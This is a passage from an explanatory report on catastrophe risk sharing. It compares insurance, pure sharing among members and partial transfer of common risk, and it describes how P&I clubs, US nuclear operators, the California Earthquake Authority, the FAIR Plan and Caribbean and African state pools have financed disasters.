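| Share of wealth lost | Loss on the log scale | Disutility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 3 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 224 |
| 100% | 10.8 | 50,000 |

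Near-total losses account for most of the expected disutility of any region that faces them. A region centred on the storm's line would accept a sure loss of about 8.8 to avoid an average loss of 4.3, so it would pay a loading of about 100 percent for reliable cover. The results therefore depend largely on the limit on losses, which is each region's wealth.

The insurer is also unusually weak, failing to pay in full after almost one storm in five. Solvency II, the European standard, allows one failure in 200 years, but the two figures are not directly comparable because every simulated year has a storm. If such storms came once every forty years, an insurer with capital of 1,000 million would roughly meet that standard.

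Real insurers can also buy reinsurance, which the simulation leaves out. Mahul cites estimates by Cummins, Doherty and Lo that the American insurance and reinsurance industry could pay 93 percent of the insured losses from a $100 billion catastrophe and 78 percent of those from a $300 billion catastrophe. In the simulation, an insurer facing a total loss of 2,000 million pays only half. Risk sharing would have less room to improve on a stronger insurer.

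The comparison assumes that the insurer can default but the pool cannot, because every region always pays its call. If the four undamaged members of the ten-member pool always refused to pay after a disaster, the six victims would bear their own losses, and the expected disutility of pure sharing would rise from 1.82 to 2.46, which is worse than insurance. If they refused after more than 57 percent of disasters, insurance would be the better choice.

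Refusal does less harm under the combined scheme because victims still receive whatever the insurer can pay. If members refused equally often under both arrangements, the combined scheme would be better than pure sharing when calls failed after more than 47 percent of disasters.

Niakh and colleagues present their results as separate maps for mild, middling and default cases, without giving overall totals. Pure sharing can be better than insurance in one kind of year and worse in another, as it is for the ten members, so ranking the arrangements requires weighting the cases by their probabilities. The maps also compare the combined scheme only with insurance, so they don't show whether it is better than pure sharing.

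### Sharing only the common part of a loss

Members can keep part of their common risk and pay an insurer to take the rest. In Doherty and Dionne's *Insurance with Undiversifiable Risk*, mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, appear to do better than shareholder-owned insurers when a risk cannot be diversified away. The paper connects this result to the American liability insurance crisis of the 1980s. A court ruling that expands liability can raise the cost of claims against many policyholders at once.

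Doherty and Schlesinger (2001), in *Insurance Contracts and Securitization*, explain how a contract can treat individual and common risk differently. In their simplest model, each member's loss is L_i + ε. The individual part, L_i, is independent across members, so a large pool can insure it at a fair price. The common part, ε, is the same for everyone and averages zero. For catastrophes, it might be slightly negative in most years and very large in a few.

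Members fully insure the individual part. They then choose what fraction b of the common part to pass to outside investors, who charge γ to take all of it. Each member's total cost is

E[L_i] + b × γ + (1 − b) × ε.

The ten members fit this formula if they share their losses equally. Each then pays 0.3 in an ordinary year and 1.8 in a disaster year. Since the average is 0.45, ε is −0.15 in an ordinary year and 1.35 in a disaster year. A loading of 30 percent on the expected loss makes γ equal to 0.135.

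| Share of common risk passed on | Cost, ordinary year | Cost, disaster year | Expected disutility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pure sharing) | 0.30 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Half | 0.44 | 1.19 | 1.73 |
| All (insurer that never defaults) | 0.585 | 0.585 | 1.79 |

These members do best by passing about half of the common risk to outsiders. Doherty and Schlesinger show that when outsiders charge more than a fair price, most people who are risk-averse should keep some of the common risk. Compared with full protection, keeping a little of the risk saves part of the charge and adds almost no disutility from uncertainty. People who dislike even tiny risks strongly enough should still pay for full protection.

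Partial protection can also be worthwhile when full protection is too expensive. For the ten members, passing on all of the common risk is worse than pure sharing if the loading is above 33 percent, but passing on a small part still helps at loadings of up to about 77 percent.

Doherty and Schlesinger propose an insurance policy that would let customers make this choice. With full cover for individual losses, the premium would be

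E[L_i] + β × λ + (1 − β) × ε,

where λ is the insurer's charge for bearing the whole common risk. A customer who chose a β of 1 would pay a fixed premium, as in ordinary insurance. At a β of 0, the customer would bear the whole common part through extra charges in bad years and dividends in good ones, as in a mutual. Ordinary policies offer only one level of participation, whereas this policy would let each customer choose.

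In practice, a disaster is more likely to multiply losses than to add the same amount to each. Doherty and Schlesinger find that an insurer may then have to pool the losses first, because a customer cannot separate out the common part of a loss without the insurer's help. The insurer can offer customers the variable premium and transfer to investors the risk of paying the customers' dividends.

Investors have far more money than insurers. Doherty and Schlesinger put the net worth of the American property and casualty insurance industry at about $300 billion in 2001, when a single catastrophe costing $50 billion to $100 billion seemed plausible. A loss of that size was less than one standard deviation of the daily value traded in American capital markets.

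One way to use this money is to issue catastrophe bonds, on which investors earn interest but lose some or all of their capital if a specified disaster occurs. The OECD paper *Financing the costs of disasters* compares these bonds with taxation in a macroeconomic model and finds that the bonds are better for welfare. That agrees with the ten-member example, in which some outside capital helps if its price is reasonable.

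Mahul points out that contracts of this kind work only if someone sells protection against the common risk and policyholders always pay their extra premiums. Passing on part of the common risk makes the second condition easier to meet. If the ten members pay the cost of an ordinary year in advance, they each owe another 1.5 after a disaster under pure sharing, but only 0.75 if they have passed on half the common risk.

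### Dividing a catastrophe programme into layers

Outside protection may come from several sources, each with its own price and capacity. Bernard, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints*, calculate how to divide a year's catastrophe losses among a pool, two reinsurers, a catastrophe bond and a public backstop. They use invented figures and cap the year's losses at 250 billion.

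They divide the total loss into layers of 0.1. The cost of holding a layer depends on p, the probability that losses exceed it. For layers that losses reach less than once in a hundred years, the costs per unit are as follows.

| Participant | Layers it can hold | Capacity | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Any | No limit | 8.92p |
| First reinsurer | Any | 30 | p^0.90 |
| Second reinsurer | Any | 30 | p^0.86 |
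| Catastrophe bond | 90 to 175 | 50 | 1.65p |
| Public backstop | 130 to 175 | 15 | 1.15p |

The pool counts rare losses at almost nine times their expected value, but it is close to neutral about frequent ones. Two further rules apply. The pool must keep at least 10 percent of each layer below 90, and the reinsurers can take no more than 52 between them. The cheapest arrangement that meets all these limits is:

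| Part of the total loss | Who pays |
|---|---|
| 0 to 32 | Pool |
| 32 to 90 | Reinsurers 90%, pool 10% |
| 90 to 130 | Catastrophe bond |
| 130 to 145 | Public backstop |
| 145 to 155 | Catastrophe bond |
| Above 155 | Pool |

Its total risk-adjusted cost is 17.05. If the pool kept all the losses, the cost would be roughly 23, judging from the loss probabilities Bernard and colleagues report. It would fall to 14.84 if the only restriction were on which layers the bond and backstop could hold. The first reinsurer would then cover the losses above 175, but with the limits in place, the reinsurers save more by using their capacity below 90.

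The pool pays for the largest losses because the other participants have no capacity left, even though it is the most expensive participant to hold them. This happens about once in 380 years. If losses reached 250, the pool would owe about 133, more than half. As in the European simulation, the result assumes the pool can collect whatever it owes.

By the same calculation, a public backstop with a capacity of 1 would lower the total cost by about 0.027 compared with having no backstop. Only 8 percent of this saving comes from replacing part of the more expensive bond with the backstop. The rest comes from using the freed part of the bond to protect the pool against larger losses.

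Additional public capacity becomes less valuable as the backstop grows. Once capacity reaches 35, the bond and backstop together fill all the layers open to them, and the value of another unit drops from about 0.015 to 0.001. Beyond 45, additional capacity has no value because the backstop cannot hold layers above 175.

Uncertainty about the probabilities can raise or lower these values. Bernard and colleagues also looked for the arrangement with the lowest worst-case cost across three catastrophe models. One of these, which includes climate change, makes losses above 130 more than twice as likely as the main model does. Under the worst-case approach, the first unit of public capacity is worth 0.050, compared with 0.027 under the main model. When the backstop reaches about 21.5, a different model has become the worst case, so another unit is worth 0.006, compared with 0.019 under the main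 model.

Bernard and colleagues calculate these costs with distortion risk measures rather than expected disutility. These measures give rare losses more weight by changing their probabilities. One more unit of loss in a given layer costs the holder the same however much they already bear, whereas under a disutility function such as e^x, each unit adds more disutility than the last. So without limits, each layer goes entirely to the participant with the lowest cost for that layer instead of being split according to risk tolerance.

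### Mutual and shareholder-owned insurers

A mutual may also be better at preventing damage. Barigozzi and colleagues compare mutual and shareholder-owned insurers when customers can reduce a loss but the contract cannot reward them for it. In their main example, each person has wealth of 2 and a 30 percent chance of losing 1. The effort of reducing the loss by a fraction e lowers utility by e².

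The shareholder-owned insurer charges a fair premium but covers only about 70 percent of each loss, to give customers some reason to limit damage. The mutual covers losses in full and divides the cost equally among its members. They might each consider only their own bill, or they might agree on the effort that is best for all of them. The last column shows the certain wealth that would give the same expected utility.

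| Arrangement | Reduction in loss | Expected utility | Equivalent certain wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder-owned insurer | 3.4% | 3.91177 | 1.705 |
| Mutual of 4, cooperating | 11.0% | 3.91306 | 1.707 |
| Mutual of 4, not cooperating | 1.4% | 3.90360 | 1.693 |
| Mutual of 4,500, cooperating | 10.2% | 3.91910 | 1.715 |
| Mutual of 4,500, not cooperating | Almost 0 | 3.90852 | 1.700 |

Even a mutual of four does better than the shareholder-owned insurer if its members cooperate, though the gain is worth only about 0.1 percent of their wealth. Without cooperation, a mutual of any size does worse. Cooperation is easier to maintain in small pools, where members can punish carelessness by making no effort in later years. If members are more risk averse, the mutual needs nine of them to outperform the insurer.

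Losses are independent in this model and the insurer never defaults, so we can learn little about catastrophes from the results. To include default in the comparison, suppose the ten members with disutility e^x form a mutual with no outside owners, pay the same premium of 0.585 and receive any surplus back. If the mutual cannot call on members for more money, it has only 5.85 in a disaster year and pays 32.5 percent of each claim.

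| Insurer for the ten members | Expected disutility |
|---|---|
| Shareholder-owned, keeps the surplus | 2.18 |
| Mutual without calls | 2.10 |
| Shareholder-owned, owners earn 11% and return the rest | 1.87 |
| Mutual with calls | 1.82 |

After a disaster, the mutual without calls pays a smaller share of each claim than the two shareholder-owned insurers, which both pay 49 percent. Its expected disutility is still lower than that of the shareholder-owned insurer that keeps its surplus, because the mutual returns almost half of the premium in ordinary years. A mutual with calls has the same final costs as pure risk sharing.

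## How existing pools have paid for disasters

Shipowners, oil companies and nuclear operators belong to schemes that can bill them after an accident. The Swedish economist Göran Skogh argued that groups like these can share risks that insurers cannot price, and he and the lawyer Michael Faure applied the idea to nuclear accidents. *Göran Skogh on Risk Sharing and Environmental Policy* (Faure and Porrini, 2017) sets out the argument and describes pools that do and do not fit it.

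### Sharing a risk that nobody can price

An insurer sets its premium before any loss occurs, so it must estimate the probability of one. For a new technology, there may be no past losses to base that estimate on. If the chance of a 100 million euro accident could be anywhere from 1 to 5 percent a year, the expected annual loss is between 1 and 5 million euros, and a cautious insurer will base its premium on a figure near the top of that range. Operators who know their own plants well and believe the lower figure will find the premium excessive.

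Members of a pool pay after a loss, so they don't have to agree on how large the risk is. In Skogh's view, they only need to accept that they all face the same risk. Skogh and Hong Wu illustrated this in 2005 with a story about two shipowners who have similar ships, cargoes, crews and routes, and no insurer to turn to.

Suppose each owner independently loses a ship worth 1 with unknown probability p, and has disutility e^x. Alone, an owner's expected disutility is 1 + p(e − 1). If they split all losses equally, it is (1 + p(√e − 1))². The difference is the benefit of sharing:

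(√e − 1)² × p(1 − p), or about 0.42 × p(1 − p).

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so both owners gain without knowing p. Later in the story, more owners join, and those with more valuable ships take larger shares. The pool closely resembles an insurer once it collects money in advance, sets safety rules and adjusts the shares as it learns which ships are riskier.

Under Skogh's conditions, members must face similar risks, or at least know how their risks compare, and be able to check one another's precautions. The pool must also be cheap to run and have enough members to spread a loss. Governments can help by imposing the same safety standards on everyone.

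Once a ship has sunk, the probability p matters again, because it affects how much future help is worth, and the other owner will pay voluntarily only if that help is worth enough. Skogh's argument is therefore a better explanation of why operators join a pool than of why they pay.

The table shows what six existing schemes collect before a disaster and what they can demand after it.

| Scheme | Paid beforehand | Owed afterwards | Used so far? |
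|---|---|---|---|
| Shipowners' clubs | Estimated calls, in instalments | Supplementary calls, and a capped call after the very largest claims | Supplementary calls only |
| US nuclear operators | Premiums for the first $500 million of cover | Up to about $166 million per reactor | No |
| California Earthquake Authority | Premiums | Up to 20 percent on top of each year's premium | No |
| California FAIR Plan | Premiums | Whatever the plan needs from insurers, with the regulator's approval | After the disasters of 1993–94 and in 2025 |
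| Caribbean state pool | Premiums | Nothing | – |
| French natural catastrophe scheme | Premiums | Nothing from policyholders, because the state pays | State guarantee, in 2000 |

### Shipowners' clubs

Protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs are non-profit mutuals that cover shipowners' liability for accidents such as oil spills. They are close to pure risk sharing, except that members now pay without waiting for a loss. West P&I's members pay an estimated call, or contribution, in four equal instalments during the year, according to its *No. 12 2025/26 Class 1 (P&I) and Class 2 (FD&D)*. If claims are higher than expected, a club can make a supplementary call.

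An owner could escape that call by leaving, so clubs charge departing members a *release call*, which frees them from later bills. In West P&I's *No. 3 2026/27 Class 1 and Class 2 Policy Year*, the release call is 7.5 percent of the estimated call for 2024/25 and 15 percent for each of the next two years. An owner with an estimated call of $1 million in each of those years would pay $375,000 to leave. The charge works like the deposits described earlier, except that the club collects it only from members who leave.

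The clubs also share large claims through the International Group of P&I Clubs. Skuld's *Renewal Update 2 policy year 2026/27* lists the layers of cover for a single claim.

| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs together |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Reinsurers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a separate contract |

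Beyond that, the clubs can make an *overspill call* on every shipowner. The London P&I Club describes the separate contract as protection for members against such a call. The group's rules cap the call for each ship at 2.5 percent of the limit an international convention would set on the owner's liability for property damage. Cover for oil pollution stops at $1 billion, so an oil spill alone could not lead to an overspill call.

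If a single accident costs $2 billion, the clubs pay $100 million and reinsurers pay the other 95 percent, but if the same total comes from twenty accidents of $100 million each, the clubs pay all of it. Shipowners therefore share the moderately large claims that arise every year and buy insurance against the rare enormous ones. Skogh's argument would suggest the opposite, since there is the least data on the rarest claims.

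A very large accident still affects all members through the price of reinsurance. In March 2024 a container ship destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. According to West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025/26*, that accident and an active hurricane season made the next reinsurance contract harder to negotiate, and premiums rose for every category of vessel. The UK P&I Club's *Circular 22.25* reports that the clubs nevertheless bought $250 million more reinsurance for 2026/27. *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27* (Corrigan, 2025) reports more claims on the shared layer in the two latest years than in the two before.

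Several clubs made unplanned supplementary calls after the 2008 financial crisis cut the value of their investments. Those calls tested whether shipowners would make up a club's investment losses, but not whether they would pay an overspill call, because there has never been one.

### Oil platforms and nuclear reactors

Oil companies have two similar pools for offshore accidents, Oil Insurance Limited and Oil Casualty Insurance Limited. They offer cover of up to $300 million, and a member bears at least the first $10 million of its own loss. Faure and Porrini report that the pools are not very popular. In interviews in 2013, representatives of BP and Shell objected that the pools distinguished too little between good and bad risks. Large companies feared having to guarantee smaller ones that were more likely to go bankrupt. Small companies may find $10 million too much to bear. In some cases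 a member must also repay the pool for part of its own damage, usually over five years, so the help is partly a loan.

These companies knew too much about their differences for Skogh's first condition to hold. The pools could charge riskier members more, but serious accidents are so rare that the measured difference between a good operator and a bad one may be small.

Nuclear operators in the United States have no choice about sharing. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, each site buys $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public, at an average premium of about $1.5 million in 2025. If an accident costs more, every operator owes an equal amount per reactor, wherever the accident happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supervises the industry, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these limits:

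- a first call of up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from the 95 reactors in the scheme;
- a further call of up to 5 percent, about $7.9 million per reactor, if the first is not enough.

Insurance and payments from reactor owners would together provide about $16.3 billion for one nuclear accident. If the damage came to $5 billion, owners would owe about $47 million per reactor. If payments are likely to use more than 15 percent of the funds, a federal court must approve a plan for which claims to pay first. Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage above the total.

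Of the six schemes, this scheme is the closest to pure sharing of a catastrophe. As Skogh's argument would lead us to expect, insurers cover the first $500 million and operators share up to thirty times as much among themselves. But Congress imposed the arrangement and capped liability, so we cannot infer that operators would have chosen it. European operators could have formed a pool for the same liability but have not. Faure and Porrini attribute this to differences in safety rules between countries, which make operators of safer plants reluctant to pay for others. European operators do have mutual pools for damage to their own plants.

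Nobody has yet had to pay a call. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, roughly half of the $140 million insurers then had available.

A full call on reactor owners could be hard to collect. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion, and regulators might close similar reactors after an accident, cutting their owners' income when payments were due. Federal rules reduce the strain by limiting the main call to about $25 million per reactor in any one year. At that rate, the whole industry would pay at most about $2.3 billion a year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years.

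### The California Earthquake Authority

The California Earthquake Authority (CEA) sells about two thirds of the state's home earthquake policies. It collects roughly $900 million a year in premiums, according to its *Public Management and Governance*, and can also borrow and make calls for extra money. The California Department of Insurance's *Report of Examination of the California Earthquake Authority* (2024) lists the resources the CEA could use to pay claims at the end of 2022.

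| Source | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| The authority's own capital | 6.06 |
| Reinsurance and similar contracts | 8.92 |
| Revenue bonds | 2.09 |
| Surcharge on policyholders | 1.00 |
| Assessments on participating insurers | 1.66 |
| Total | 19.73 |

The total was still $19.7 billion at the end of 2025 (Gallin, 2026, *CEA's total reinsurance limit rose to $7.912bn at year-end 2025*), which is 3 percent of the $653 billion of property the authority covers. Its board aims to be able to pay for an event expected once every 350 to 500 years, a stricter target than Europe's once every 200.

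Surcharges on policyholders provide only a twentieth of the total. Under the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the authority can borrow up to $1 billion only after it runs out of capital and reinsurance. It can then repay the debt by adding at most 20 percent a year to each premium. The $1 billion is a lifetime limit, so once the authority has levied the full amount, it can never levy another surcharge.

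Charging 20 percent on premiums of $900 million brings in $180 million a year. Repaying $1 billion would take more than five years, even without interest. If a third of policyholders left, it would take more than eight years, because the authority could not charge the remaining policyholders more.

Policyholders who ignore the surcharge bill lose both their earthquake policy and their ordinary home insurance, which is the kind of bundled penalty that Mahul recommends. But the law requires the bill to come with a notice, in large bold type, explaining that they can avoid the surcharge by cancelling the earthquake policy alone and keep their home insurance.

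If all the money ran out, policyholders might receive only a percentage of their claims or be paid in instalments, according to a Standard & Poor's analysis reported by Insurance Journal (2007). The state does not have to replace borrowing that fails. None of this has happened, because California had no major earthquake between the authority's start in 1996 and the department's examination.

### The Los Angeles fires

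The California FAIR Plan covers properties that ordinary insurers refuse. Every company licensed to sell property insurance in the state must belong to it, and they share its profits and losses in proportion to the premiums each collected two years earlier. The households it covers are therefore customers of the pool, not members.

The fires of January 2025 burned areas where California's FAIR Plan had many customers. The plan expected to pay about $4 billion, but it had $510 million of retained earnings and would receive a net $1.45 billion from reinsurers by April. On 11 February it asked to collect $1 billion from its member insurers. The California Insurance Commissioner's *Order No. 2025-1* (2025) approved the request the same day and gave the insurers 30 days to pay after receiving their bills. Without the money, the plan would have run short by the end of March. PropertyCasualty360's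 *California approves FAIR Plan Association assessment after historic wildfire losses* (2025) gives the plan's projected cash at the end of June as −$694 million without the money and $306 million with it.

The call worked, and by January 2026 the plan had handled about 5,400 claims from the two main fires and paid nearly $3.5 billion, according to the California FAIR Plan's *One Year Later*. The money also arrived much faster than it could have from Californian earthquake policyholders or American nuclear operators. The previous calls, after fires in 1993 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994, had raised only $260 million.

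Insurers passed part of the cost on to their customers. Faegre Drinker's *Navigating California's $1 Billion FAIR Plan Assessments on Member Insurers* (2025) explains that, with the regulator's approval, they can recover half of what they pay toward the first $1 billion and all of any amount above that. A company with a tenth of the market would owe $100 million of a $1 billion assessment and could pass on $50 million. The median homeowner's fee was $28 a year for two years, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara defeats attempt to undermine California insurance market* (2026).

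Most of those homeowners were not customers of the FAIR Plan, so households in safer places helped to pay for losses in more dangerous ones. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog sued, arguing that insurers could now pass on the plan's losses without sharing its profits. In *Consumer Watchdog v. Lara* (2026), a Los Angeles Superior Court judge held that the law on sharing governs what insurers owe one another, not what they later charge their customers. Consumer Watchdog has appealed (Mealey's, *Watchdog Group Appeals Ruling That Permitted FAIR Plan Assessment Pass-Through*, 2026).

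Another fire could lead to a much larger call. The California FAIR Plan insured $768 billion of property in June 2026, 3.5 times as much as in September 2022, and KQED puts its direct cash balance at $200 million to $400 million. The plan has also bought less reinsurance than it intended. In the year to February 2026, it would have had to find $3.64 billion itself after a $7.1 billion fire loss, according to the California Department of Insurance's *California FAIR Plan Association Exam Report*.

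The department considers this protection inadequate and observes that the members have chosen to insure part of the risk themselves, which is in effect pure sharing. The price of reinsurance helps explain why. In 2024–25 the plan paid $424 million for $2.63 billion of cover, about 16 cents per dollar, whereas a call on members costs them nothing until a fire happens. Since the 2025 fires the plan has arranged a line of credit and a $750 million catastrophe bond, and a new state law lets it borrow through public bonds.

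### How members avoid a call

The FAIR Plan can collect quickly from insurers because they must belong to it to do business in California. Refusing to pay a call could cost an insurer far more than the call itself. But an insurer can reduce its share of future calls by selling fewer policies, and the Department of Insurance says that fear of large calls had driven insurers to withdraw from the state. Their former customers may then turn to the FAIR Plan, which increases the risk for the insurers that stay. The department responded by letting insurers pass part of the cost on to their customers.

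Because shares depend on premiums from two years earlier, a company that leaves still owes money for a while, much like a shipowner paying a release call. Insurers have contested how long this lasts. The judge in the Consumer Watchdog case cites *Ohio Casualty v. Garamendi*, a 2006 decision about companies that had stopped selling the relevant insurance in California but faced continuing obligations to share losses.

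Credit rating agencies have been more skeptical of plans to collect money from households. R Street Institute's *Managing the CEA's growth would be easier with this one small fix* notes that they did not count the earthquake authority's policyholder surcharge, then worth $430 million, when judging whether it could pay claims. The authority had to hold other funds instead. California changed the law in 2018 to make the surcharge easier to borrow against, and the authority now counts $1 billion of it toward its ability to pay claims.

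Faure and Porrini cite evidence that informal sharing among farmers in poor countries seems to work for mild and moderate bad weather but tends to fail when the weather is extreme. Californian insurers paid a $1 billion call in 2025, a year when their own fire claims exceeded their premiums. But this was a modest test, because the call was divided among all the state's property insurers and half of it was recoverable. No scheme described here has collected a call that threatened to ruin its members, or a large call from households free to cancel.

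### Pools of Caribbean and African states

Sovereign states are hard to force to contribute after a disaster, so the main pools of states collect premiums in advance. Papers on risk sharing often cite the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (now CCRIF), but it is an insurer owned for its members' benefit rather than a pure sharing scheme. Governments buy policies from CCRIF, which in turn buys reinsurance. Its payments depend on the measured strength of a storm and a model of the likely loss, so no one has to inspect the damage first.

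Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025. The World Bank (2025) estimated the physical damage at $8.8 billion, or 41 percent of the country's annual output. Within 14 days, CCRIF paid $70.8 million under the wind and storm surge policy and $21.1 million under the rainfall policy, its largest combined payout. Jamaica also had a catastrophe bond, which paid its full $150 million. *Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa*, from the Inter-American Development Bank, adds up the other money available.

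| Source | Millions of dollars | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| CCRIF | 91.9 | 1.0% |
| Catastrophe bond | 150 | 1.7% |
| All funds arranged in advance, including these two | up to 662 | 7.5% |
| The same, with a later IMF disbursement | 1,077 | 12.2% |

Jamaica had bought only limited cover from CCRIF, and the money was meant for urgent public spending such as food, shelter and utility repairs. Much of the damage was to private property. The small percentages therefore do not mean that CCRIF failed to pay what it owed, but they do show how little of a national catastrophe the pool insures. When CCRIF announced its first Melissa payment, it put its total payouts to all members since it began at $462 million, which is about 5 percent of the damage from this one storm.

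Jamaica's neighbours would have paid far more under pure risk sharing. If ten economies of Jamaica's size had divided the damage equally, each would have owed $880 million, or 4 percent of its annual output, and many Caribbean states are much smaller than Jamaica. Instead, outside investors lost the $150 million from Jamaica's catastrophe bond. Jamaica replaced it in May 2026 with a $200 million bond that covers four hurricane seasons, according to the World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica 2026 Cat Bond*.

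African Risk Capacity, a pool for member states of the African Union, sells similar policies, mainly against drought. Its experience in Malawi in 2016 shows the weakness of paying by formula. The country had a severe drought, but the pool's model at first indicated that no payment was due, because it was set up for a slower-growing maize than most farmers had planted. After correcting the model, the pool paid about $8 million. Inspecting the damage would have caught the error sooner, but inspection is slow, and speed is the main attraction of these policies.

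### When the state pays the rest

Skogh thought the state should cover only the top layer of losses from a catastrophe, following principles that Faure and Porrini list. State cover should exclude small losses and insurable risks, because public money would otherwise undermine existing pools. It should apply to events that people could not have foreseen or could reasonably have ignored, so that all citizens can regard themselves as facing a similar risk. Victims who neglected obvious precautions might receive nothing.

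France has a roughly similar scheme, although it covers foreseeable floods as well as unexpected events. Private insurers sell the cover and can reinsure it with the Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR), a state-owned company. CCR is funded by premiums and has an unlimited state guarantee, which it drew on in 2000.

An unlimited state guarantee resembles the combined scheme, with taxpayers paying the calls. Taxpayers cannot cancel, and the state can borrow at once and collect later, so the guarantee avoids the two problems that weaken California's earthquake surcharge. However, taxpayers' liability has no cap, and those in safe areas subsidize those in dangerous ones. France's guarantee has not yet had to cover a loss large enough to strain the state's finances.

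Proposals for a European Union scheme also add a layer of public money above private insurance. A 2013 European Commission paper on disaster insurance, quoted by Faure and Porrini, suggested that governments could act as insurers or reinsurers of last resort once damage passed a certain level. In December 2024 the European Central Bank and the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, proposed two linked arrangements. One would reinsure private losses across countries and perils in return for risk-based premiums. The other would be a fund to help governments rebuild public infrastructure if they had taken agreed steps to reduce damage.

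Member states would pay into the fund in advance, according to their risk. Like the Caribbean and African pools, the fund would not depend on states agreeing to pay a neighbour's bill after a disaster.
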